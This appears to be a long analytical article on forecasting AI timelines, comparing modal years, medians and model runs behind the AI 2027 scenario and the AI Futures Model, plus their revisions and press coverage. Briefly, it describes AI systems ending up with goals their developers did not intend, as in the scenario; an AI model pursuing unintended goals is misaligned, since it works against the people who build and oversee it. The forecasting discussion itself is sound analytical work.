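All three rows describe the same forecast, and none of the scales is the correct one. A modeller of time horizons faces the same choice, because months per doubling and doublings per year are equally reasonable measures of growth.

Unlike the most likely path, the median gap doesn't depend on whether the forecaster measures years, logarithms or speeds. Half the gaps are shorter than 2 years in each case, and the probability of reaching C by a given date also stays the same.

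### Why nothing surprising happens on the likeliest path

The most likely path can mislead even when no delays are skewed. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI forecasts, one reader gave the example of a computer that colours each pixel of an image independently, with a 51 percent chance of black and a 49 percent chance of white. Each pixel is more likely to be black, so the most likely image is completely black.

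If a computer draws an image of 100 by 100 pixels, and each pixel independently has a 51 percent chance of being black and is otherwise white, the most likely image is all black. Its probability is 0.51^10,000, a decimal point followed by more than 2,900 zeros. About 95 percent of the images the computer draws are between 48 and 50 percent white and look like grey static. Any particular grey image is even less likely than the black one, but there are vastly more of them.

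Aboulalaâ makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which happens about once in 38,000 tries, while more than nine tries in ten give between 85 and 95 heads. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) uses a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and observes that few people would answer "all heads" if asked what to expect from many tosses. The mistake of expecting the likeliest sequence is probably easier to make with a story, because the writer chooses one event at a time and never sees the whole set of possible stories.

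The likeliest path leaves out surprises, even when at least one is likely to happen. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month of something "super crazy" happening. A writer who chooses the likeliest outcome every month will never include such an event. Over five years, a history with no such event is the likeliest single history, but its probability is only 0.97^60, or 16 percent, so the chance of at least one such event is 84 percent.

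The problem also affects a simulation's inputs. *Bayesian inference* (2024) draws 100,000 random points with 30 coordinates each. If every coordinate follows the standard bell curve, the likeliest point has all its coordinates at zero, but a typical point is about 5.4 standard deviations away from it. If a computer drew the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters independently, all of them would fall inside their own 80 percent ranges in about 1 run in 1,600 (0.8^33). A run with every parameter at its likeliest value would therefore be unusual. Its dates may still be fairly ordinary, because in other runs high values of some parameters can offset low values of others.

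The likeliest path can be a good guide when a few outcomes hold nearly all the probability. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the mode, or likeliest outcome, is a typical sample from a distribution with such extremely low entropy. If each of ten steps had a 99.5 percent chance of going as expected, the likeliest path would have a 95 percent chance of coming true. A forecaster could sensibly write one path for next month's train timetable, but the published ranges for AI milestones are far too wide for this.

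### The exchange with Lifland

The LessWrong discussion began with how to judge AI 2027 against later events. Lifland wrote that the scenario had been faster than the team's median but close to most of the writers' modes, which were around 2027 or 2028. A reader replied that Kokotajlo had used "mode" differently, to mean the path found by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The reader pointed out that adding a series of conditional modes doesn't give the overall mode, and that when delays are right-skewed, it generally gives too early a date.

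Lifland answered that he had meant only the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. He thought the mode was not well defined for most other choices in the scenario, because it depends on how the writer groups the possibilities and which earlier events they take as given.

One of his examples was an AI's goals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 30 percent chance of ending up with the goals its developers want and a 7 percent chance of ending up with each of ten specific unwanted goals. A writer who compares all eleven possibilities will choose the good outcome. A writer who first asks whether the AI has the right goals will choose "no", which has a 70 percent chance, and then one of the ten unwanted goals. Both writers chose the most likely option each time, but their stories end very differently. The AI 2027 team asked the broad question first.

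Lifland's other example was algorithmic improvements. If the team had asked month by month whether each possible improvement would arrive, the answer might always have been no, or yes only very late. Instead, they assumed that some would probably arrive before the superhuman coder, and chose the ones they thought most likely. The scenario therefore includes a way for an AI to feed its internal state back to itself without putting it into words, and a memory that several copies of the AI share. Lifland acknowledged that each might have had less than a 50% chance of arriving so soon.

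The length of the periods matters in the same way. In the three-gap example, the chance that A arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, never exceeds 39 percent, so a writer who asks each year whether A arrives will always answer no, and the story will never reach A. A writer who uses three-year periods will have A arrive in the first one, with a probability of 69 percent. The year-by-year writer makes the opposite error to the chain of modes, which put A at 1.05 years. A step-by-step storyline is too fast when the writer asks how long each step will take and uses the peak of a skewed distribution, and too slow when the writer asks whether an unlikely event will happen in each short period.

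Lifland said the team chose what felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating it, but also tried to keep the whole trajectory plausible and avoid a "degenerate" one with too few surprises. In the AXRP interview, he said they probably should have included more surprises, though he added that each strange event gives critics something specific and improbable to object to.

He separately explained there where the year came from. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in 2024. That median had moved later by the time of publication, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The numerical forecasts for timelines and takeoff came late in the project, so they changed little in the story.

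The reader's objection is therefore correct about the method, but it doesn't show that the team got 2027 by adding up the most likely gaps. Other evidence supports Lifland's claim about the modal year. Schwarz, who writes for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coding later than the AI Futures forecasters did. But he agrees in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that all the model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years. The forecasters' medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. Forecasters whose medians differed by five years could accept much the same mode, so agreement on the modal year is weak evidence that their expectations are similar.

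### Likely steps in an unlikely story

A storyline makes many claims at once, and all of them have to be true for the story to be true. The probability of a whole story is

P(story) = P(first event) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

If each event in a path has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, five events have a 33 percent chance of all happening, and ten have an 11 percent chance. A reader may therefore find every step of a ten-event path convincing even though the whole path is unlikely.

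A scenario can be much likelier if its events tend to occur together. If three claims each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, depending on how much they tend to be false together. But a scenario can't be likelier than its least likely detail. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AIs adopt in AI 2027 a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. On those numbers, the complete scenario had at most a 20 percent chance, even before accounting for its dates, its politics or the theft of the model.

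Kokotajlo accepts this, saying in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that a fully worked-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, and that its writer will certainly get many things wrong. He had already used the period-by-period method of AI 2027 in *What 2026 looks like* (2021) to write a history of the years 2022 to 2026.

That essay is useful evidence because the five years it covers are nearly over. It described AI developers shifting from making models bigger to running them for longer before they answer, and AI assistants arriving in 2026. It also described a dispute between the United States and China over chips, but placed it in 2024, when it actually came in 2022. Other parts were wrong. The chip shortage didn't ease in 2024, companies didn't build their agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy,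 and AI propaganda didn't split Americans into political groups with separate internets.

The essay was false as a complete history, as almost any such history would be, but it described the direction of AI development better than its author had expected. He says he was partly lucky with the exact years. One success, assessed mainly by the author and an admiring interviewer, doesn't establish that the method is reliable. It does show that a storyline can be informative even when the whole is very unlikely to come true, if readers judge its claims separately.

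### Choose a quantity first

Kokotajlo thinks storylines complement ordinary probability forecasts. Writing out each step can reveal gaps that no one can fill in a future that seemed reasonable in outline, or show that a seemingly absurd one follows from unremarkable steps. It also raises questions that a forecaster wouldn't otherwise have thought to ask. While writing the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo began to wonder how chatbots would describe themselves and their place in the world, and he added a section about it. Lifland values a concrete scenario because critics can point to the event they think won't happen.

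None of these uses requires the story to be the most likely one. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners can disagree about how likely an attack is and still agree to plan for it, because it is plausible and would do great damage. For this kind of planning, an unlikely path with serious consequences may be more useful than the most likely one.

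Forecasting what will probably happen requires a different method, which another participant in the LessWrong exchange borrowed from physics. Knowing the likeliest arrangement of every particle in a box of gas isn't useful to physicists, so they study quantities such as pressure, which enormous numbers of arrangements have in common. A forecaster can likewise choose a quantity that matters, calculate it on every sampled path, and report the distribution of the results.

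At Lifland's rate of 3 percent a month, the most likely month-by-month history of a five-year period contains no surprising events, but the most likely number of surprising events in that period is one.

| Surprising events in five years | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 or more | 27% |

The right quantity depends on the decision. A legislator who needs rules in place before milestone C would want to know the chance that C arrives within five years, which is a little under a quarter in the three-gap example with independent gaps. Someone worried about having too little time to react after milestone B would want to know the chance that the gap from B to C is less than a year, which is 19 percent. A single path doesn't give either probability. A writer who still wants to tell one story can choose a sampled run close to the median on the quantities that matter,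 though its other details will be arbitrary.

Managers of large projects already work this way. GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* warns that a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* recommends simulating the length of every activity. A manager can then promise a date that, for example, 70 percent of simulation runs meet.

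GAO tried this on a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas that had to be finished by 29 August 2011. The simulation covered 6,098 activities and gave the project less than a 1 percent chance of finishing even by 20 October. The median date was 1 March 2012. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted the building on 14 December 2011, between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated dates. The official date was unrealistic, as the simulation had indicated, but the simulation's median was two and a half months too late. One early finish doesn't show that the range was wrong, since 5 to 10 percent of projects should finish that early if the range is right. The simulation also assumed that managers would take no further steps to reduce the risks, and the forecast may have prompted them to.

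## What is lost when a forecast is reported as one year or one storyline?

Many readers took the year in the title *AI 2027* for the date the writers expected. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or close to it. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median.

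### Why the scenario kept 2027

Kokotajlo, the lead writer, had held a median of 2027 since late 2022 and still held it when the team began drafting in January 2024. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because he was convinced by the chain-of-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing as part of the team's forecasting work. By then the story was almost finished, and it was published two months later.

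Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, said at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that AI progress will be at least that fast.

One critic found it disingenuous to pick the most likely year when the two medians were 2028 and 2031, and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030. The critic argued that if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, the public will dismiss the forecasters and miss their point. Another reader replied that forecasters should warn people about a grave risk that could arrive much sooner than people expect, even if the chance of it coming that soon is below 50 percent. Lifland argued that a modal year is fine if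 it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about what it is. He added that the story was meant to give Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, though pushing for dates between their two views would probably have been reasonable.

Lifland's range is a real restriction, because a mode can fall outside it. For a lognormal wait, the chance that the milestone arrives before the modal date depends only on the log-scale spread:

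P(arrival before the mode) = Φ(−spread)

Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below *x*. A spread of 0.8, as in the three-gap example, gives a share of 21 percent. The share drops below 15 percent once the spread exceeds about 1.04. At that spread, the 90th-percentile wait is 14 times as long as the 10th-percentile wait. A forecaster with a wider spread can't use the mode under Lifland's rule.

On Alexander's description, AI 2027 is at about the 20th percentile and passes. But its later dates are harder to defend. The takeoff simulation started from the story's own date for the coder, yet its median for superintelligence was four months later than the date in the race ending. The story's date for superintelligence is therefore probably at a lower percentile than its date for the coder, perhaps below the 15th.

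The team did less well on openness. Alexander disclosed the medians on his blog at launch, and the scenario stressed its uncertainty in several places. But the team didn't add the plain statement about modal years to the scenario's opening page until November 2025, and it later acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

### The "delay" of January 2026

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025, and within weeks several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted a prediction of superintelligence in late 2027 with a "revised prediction" of 2034. Those dates are about seven years apart, but the article described the delay as about three years.

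The first date was the writers' modal year, while the second came from a single run of the new model with every parameter at its median, using Lifland's parameters, the default on the model's website. The AI Futures Project complained that The Independent, The Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all compared the two dates and treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. It also objected that some articles implied the team had once been confident about 2027. The team wrote to the publications, and the only one that answered denied making a mistake. The team then changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

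To prevent further confusion, the team listed its modal years, its median dates and the dates from runs that used median parameters separately. It also reported the models' outputs separately from each forecaster's all-things-considered forecast.

| Statistic | Milestone | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' modal year | AGI | 2027 | – |
| Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
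| Lifland's all-things-considered median | AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Lifland's all-things-considered median | Superhuman coder | 2030 | – |
| Model medians from two methods | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 | – |
| Median-parameter run, Lifland's settings | Superintelligence | – | 2034 |

The newspapers in effect subtracted the top row from the bottom one. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. The Independent's figure of three years was about right, but the dates it printed with that figure were not comparable.

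The table also shows how far a median-parameter run can be from the median over all runs. Lifland wrote in January 2026 that his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's output. If he meant the median over all runs, the model's median for AGI was mid-2036. The median-parameter run reached superintelligence, a much harder milestone, about two years before that.

A single year also hides how much of the forecast is the forecaster's own adjustment. In April 2025 Lifland's date for the superhuman coder was later than the date from either version of the model, because he allowed for the possibility that the model was mistaken or missing important factors. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update reported that he thought his date of 2030 looked more accurate than the model's. In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder (AC) was about 1.5 years later than the new model's,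 and his median for AGI was 1.5 years earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. The time between his two medians was therefore about three years shorter than in the model. Reporting either date alone would have hidden that he expected a faster takeoff than his own model projected.

The news of a delay soon went out of date as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The move from 2028 to 2030 was also small compared with earlier changes in Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the team's reconstruction puts at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November.

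Until August 2026, readers also couldn't tell whether the dates allowed for government action and other non-technical slowdowns. The team's supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They have since agreed to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government pause made an AC arrive later than forecast, that wouldn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

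### A graph that did not come from the model

A line on a graph can mislead in the same way as a single year. A side note in AI 2027 about why the team forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027 showed METR's measured time horizons with a steep curve through them and into the future. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of this graph, adding new AI systems as they came out. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo described a new measurement as consistent with it, although both said this was only weak evidence.

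As titotal found, details of the graph didn't match METR's data. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out the two earliest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve badly. The team corrected both errors in later versions, but the curve was still a simplified sketch, not a run of the model.

Lifland then checked the published curve against the simulation by plotting it beside the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. He concluded that the curve did not represent the model, and the team apologised for not making it more faithful.

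The error changed how accurate the forecast appeared. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, which reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Compared with the published curve, it was growing at only 0.66 times the predicted pace, so someone judging by the graph would have concluded that AI progress was about a third slower than forecast.

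Replacing the sketch with a real run doesn't fully solve the problem, because many paths lead to the same date. The central run from the old model has an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. A path that the team built by hand in the newer model, also to match AI 2027's speed, has a horizon of about a year at that point. A three-month horizon this December would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second.

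### Grading the world against one story

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the storyline as a forecasting tool. They write a detailed trajectory, later estimate how fast events are moving compared with it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of their forecast to match. In its first grading, the AI Futures Project checked 15 numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though results for individual predictions varied widely.

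| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent, from a starting point of 72 |
| Leading company's annual revenue at $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leading company | A gap of perhaps 0 to 2 months |

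The overall figure depends on how the graders average such results. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while taking the predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The graders prefer to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do.

Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research, scored 17 percent, one of the lowest scores. In a discussion on the AI blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the starting estimate had been revised. After AI 2027 came out, a METR study led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. The project said its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.3 and predicts 1.5 a year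 later, but the real figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift rose by the predicted 0.2, but a grader using the original curve would find no progress.

In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used 75. Some of that rise may come from changes in what the team counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It kept a survey measure of public attention to AI, where its prediction had been furthest off. In a discussion of the update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo accepted that the team perhaps should have left this measure out, since public attention does not change how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have made the forecast earlier.

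The average also hides places where events diverged from the scenario rather than lagging behind it. In the scenario, China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its best researchers into one project. The team thinks it would probably have heard if that had happened, and counts the prediction as more of a miss. Slowing the scenario by a quarter would still leave the nationalisation in it, a few months later.

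### Turning a pace into a date

To get a date, the forecasters divide the scenario's timetable by the measured pace:

months from April 2025 = months in the scenario / pace

In AI 2027, takeoff lasts throughout 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication.

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
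|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

In its first grading, the team also accounted for the slowdown it expects in the growth of compute and staff. It set the AI Futures Model's parameters to reproduce the 65 percent dates without that slowdown, then turned the slowdown back on. In the resulting forecast, takeoff runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

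This calculation lengthens every stage of the scenario by the same factor, including the stage where AI does most of the research. That would be correct if progress were slower by the same factor at every stage. Suppose the speed of progress at each level of capability is the speed of human researchers multiplied by the speedup they get from AI. If researchers work at 65 percent of the assumed speed and AI helps as much as the scenario assumes, every stage takes 1/0.65 times as long, even with a feedback loop.

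We can learn little from events before takeoff about how much AI will help during it. In an invented example, AI multiplies research speed by 1.2 on average before takeoff and by 20 during it. The measured pace before takeoff is 65 percent in all three rows below, but for different reasons.

| Extra speed from AI, compared with the scenario | Speed of human research, compared with the scenario | Pace before takeoff | Length of takeoff |
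|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 71% | 65% | 32 months |
| The same | 65% | 65% | 18 months |
| Twice as much | 56% | 65% | 11 months |

In the first row, halving AI's contribution lowers the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.1 before takeoff, which graders would hardly notice, but from 20 to 10.5 during takeoff. In the last row, progress before takeoff is a third slower than in the scenario, but takeoff itself is faster. Only the middle row matches the even stretch.

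AI 2027 itself warns that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, while the events it describes in 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. It says the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Comparing the forecast through 2026 with what happened is a reasonable check on when takeoff might begin, but a weak one on how long it would last.

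The stretched story didn't match either forecaster's expectations at the time of the first grading. Its takeoff started in mid-2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's 2029 median for full coding automation, but lasted two years, twice as long as he expected. Lifland also expected a takeoff of about two years, but starting in the early 2030s. In August, Kokotajlo treated the 75 percent pace as one more piece of evidence and moved his date for the AC one month earlier because of it. A small adjustment seems about right, especially since the pace is measured against a story he helped write.

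### Reporting a date with its uncertainty

Surveys have the same problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-analysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers whose published median for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The distribution behind that median gives a 20 percent chance by 2031 and an 80 percent chance only by 2110. Adamczewski also found that the 2047 date had been reported far more widely than the later date for the full automation of labour, so the public mostly saw the earlier of two answers to similar questions.

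Adamczewski recommends never reducing such results to the year with a 50 percent chance. He says a writer with room for only one sentence should give two points on the distribution. His own version, which combines the answers to the two questions, is that experts think full automation is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 (20 percent) but probably will be by 2103 (80 percent). A writer with more room should add how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. Adamczewski has very little confidence that his way of combining the answers is better than the original one, and the choice moves the dates considerably, but his advice about wording doesn't depend on which method is used.

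The August 2026 update contains a forecast that fits this format. The model gave an AC a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. A newspaper could print that in one sentence: Halstead gives AI a 60 percent chance of being able to replace a leading AI company's programmers by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

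## How much of the forecast comes from the modeller's choices?

Halstead used his judgement to lower the model's 70 percent to 60, because more runs couldn't have shown how far to lower it. A Monte Carlo simulation shows how much the dates vary when the parameters vary within their chosen ranges. It doesn't show uncertainty about the model itself, such as whether the equations have the right form. Every run uses the same equations, so an error in them can shift all the resulting dates together without widening the spread.

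The AI Futures Project's own models show how large this second kind of uncertainty can be. With Lifland's parameters, half the runs of the April 2025 time-horizon model reached a superhuman coder by August 2027, compared with 9 percent of runs of the December 2025 model. Both figures are correct counts of runs, but at most one can be the probability of a superhuman coder by that date.

To turn shares of runs into a probability about the world, a forecaster has to decide how much to trust each model:

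P(by a date) = w₁ × (share in model 1) + w₂ × (share in model 2) + …

The weights *w* add up to 1. Someone who gives the newer model 80 percent of the weight and the older one 20 percent gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 50, or about 17 percent. The weights are a matter of judgement, and some weight should go to models that nobody has built.

Disagreement between models also widens the range of dates. Suppose two equally credible models each have a standard deviation of 2 years, but their mean dates are 6 years apart. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 years, so a reader who sees only one model will think the date is almost twice as certain as it is.

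Modellers discover some omissions only after publication. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model let new algorithms improve AI systems without allowing for the time needed to retrain them. This made takeoff somewhat too fast, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that there may be similar omissions it hasn't thought of. Halstead tries to allow for such omissions by adjusting the length of the simulated takeoffs. The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, which could speed up a slow takeoff, so he gives each run an equal chance of no maximum length or a maximum of ten, five or two years. He also gives each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, in case some necessary steps can't happen in parallel. The simulations then reflect some of the uncertainty about the model, but the limits he chose are also guesses.

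Lifland's adjustments for takeoff are also large. In December 2025, the model put the chance of going from an Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence within three years at 43 percent, and he raised it to 60 percent. At the time, Kokotajlo thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the parameters.

Climate researchers have faced a similar confusion between the share of scenarios that reach an outcome and the probability of that outcome. RCP8.5, a high-warming scenario developed in 2007, was at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available. Those scenarios weren't designed to be equally likely, so this didn't mean the world had a 10 percent chance of exceeding it. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined experts' probabilities for future emissions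 with a simple climate model, and put the chance of exceeding the scenario's level of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 at about 0.5 percent.

Their results also show that adding a missing source of uncertainty can raise the estimated chance of an extreme outcome. The chance that emissions would exceed those in the scenario's successor was only 3 in 10,000. The chance of exceeding 8.5 watts was about 50 in 10,000, largely because that calculation also included uncertainty about how the carbon cycle and methane respond to warming. Even the larger figure is reliable only if the experts' probabilities for emissions are right.

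### Which inputs move the date most?

A sensitivity analysis measures how far a result moves when one input changes. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, the doubling ratio *d*, could move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date corresponds to a *d* of 1, which means plain exponential growth.

The effect of *d* depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's parameters, changing to exponential growth delayed the AC only to 2034. Much of the difference probably comes from the time horizon an AC is assumed to need. Kokotajlo's median at the time was three years, while Kwa put the model's usual requirement at about 125 years. The table shows the geometric series for both requirements, starting from a horizon of 30 minutes and a first doubling of 5.5 months, the forecasters' median estimate before April 2026.

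| | AC needs a 3-year horizon | AC needs a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 8 percent easier (*d* = 0.92) | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Every doubling equally hard (*d* = 1) | 6.2 years | 8.7 years |

Changing *d* adds 2.3 years in the first column and 4.1 in the second. In the full model, growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, well before the later dates, which delays them further. Someone who tested *d* only with Kokotajlo's settings would underestimate how much it can change the forecast.

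The assumption that AI speeds up AI research has a similarly large effect in the AI 2027 model that used a chain of gaps. When titotal removed the speed-up that occurs before the superhuman coder arrives, Lifland's median date moved later by four years. The most likely year stayed the same, so a reader who looked only at that year would have missed the change.

Kwa also tested his own eight-parameter model. He fixed one parameter, drew the others from their usual ranges, and found the median year in which AI could do 99 percent of AI research tasks. He then repeated this with other values of the fixed parameter. The median year depended most on β, the difficulty of finding further software improvements, and 1/*v*, the difficulty of turning capability into automation.

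Neither β nor 1/*v* moved the median very far by itself. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median was 2034. The median reached 2036 only when 1/*v* was above 3.6, which means that AI needs more than about 37 times (e^3.6) as much effective compute to go from doing 50 percent of tasks to 73 percent. Kwa concludes that a median after 2036 would take high values of both β and 1/*v*. Labour's share of the returns to research hardly mattered, because AI-assisted labour and compute both grow quickly in the model.

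This analysis changes the numbers in Kwa's equations but not the equations themselves, so automation, for example, follows the same S-shaped curve on every path. A reader who added more bottlenecks to the model found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years, while the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute seemed to matter a lot. One of the AI Futures Model's developers told Kwa that his model's probability of 99 percent automation before 2040 looked implausibly high. Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain, but he didn't want to widen the model's ranges just to match them, since the difference probably reflects things the model leaves out.

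### Five years between two models

The AI Futures Model predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model did. The AI Futures Project explains the difference by comparing two runs with every parameter at its median, one reaching the milestone in January 2027 and the other in December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
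| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year change comes partly from adding β and partly from giving AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder less credit for speeding up research. Half of the reduction in credit comes from fixing the interpolation bug, and half from replacing the old model's more optimistic choice of curve. The bug therefore accounts for less than one of the five years.

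The team says the modelling improvements changed its views more than the new data did. It attributes 0.6 of a year to measured 80 percent time horizons growing more slowly than it had expected. Even if the slower projections for compute and staff also count as evidence, new evidence accounts for less than two of the five years.

The five-year delay also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. When time horizons grow exponentially, the old model's median-parameter run reaches a superhuman coder in September 2028, which makes the delay three and a quarter years. The team chose the superexponential version because growth is also superexponential under the new model's median settings.

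The next revision depended much more on data. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the same geometric series, with a *d* of 0.92, the shorter doubling time brings the AC forward by about 13 months and his lower horizon requirement by another 2. His median actually moved by about a year and a half. Some of the change in doubling time came from re-analysing old results, but most of the revision came from faster progress than the team had expected.

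### Do different models agree?

Models with quite different structures now give fairly similar dates, although their milestones differ. The AI Futures Project reports the results for the two older models in the table, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE.

| Model | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's settings | AGI | 2040 |
| Full Takeoff Model, updated for recent progress | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
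| GATE, median settings | AGI | 2034 |
| AI 2027 time-horizon model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025), Lifland's settings | AC | Late 2030 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025), Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
| METR's model | 99 percent of AI research tasks | 2032 |

Updating the inputs of the Full Takeoff Model moved its forecast date by roughly ten years, because compute and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected. That shift is larger than the gap between the dates most current models give. Their agreement on the early 2030s therefore seems to depend heavily on similar assumptions about how fast compute and software are improving.

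Kwa takes the agreement as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. In his note for METR, he suggests that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down. By a wall he means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new things to scale up. His own model already includes the slowdown in compute and labour. With these exceptions, the claim leaves out some of the main reasons the milestone might come late.

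The models also aren't independent of one another. Davidson's work inspired much of the AI 2027 model, and Kwa based his equations on the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values partly from other forecasting models. If the models share a mistaken assumption about how AI automates research, they could agree and still be wrong.

Forecasters can disagree substantially even when they use the same model. The table gives their all-things-considered medians for the AC and the ranges that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026.

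| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80 percent range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The three work together and see much the same evidence, yet their August medians are more than two years apart, and the late ends of their ranges differ by 40 years. The team's November update focused on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the dates it extrapolated from recent trends aren't directly comparable with these forecasts.

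### Six curves for the same data

The choice of curve can matter more than the choice of parameters. To show this, the physicist titotal drew six curves, without endorsing any of them. A modeller with a plausible reason to ignore certain points could argue that any one of them fits METR's time horizons as they stood in 2025. For each curve, the table shows when AI would reach the 80 percent horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

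| Assumption | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
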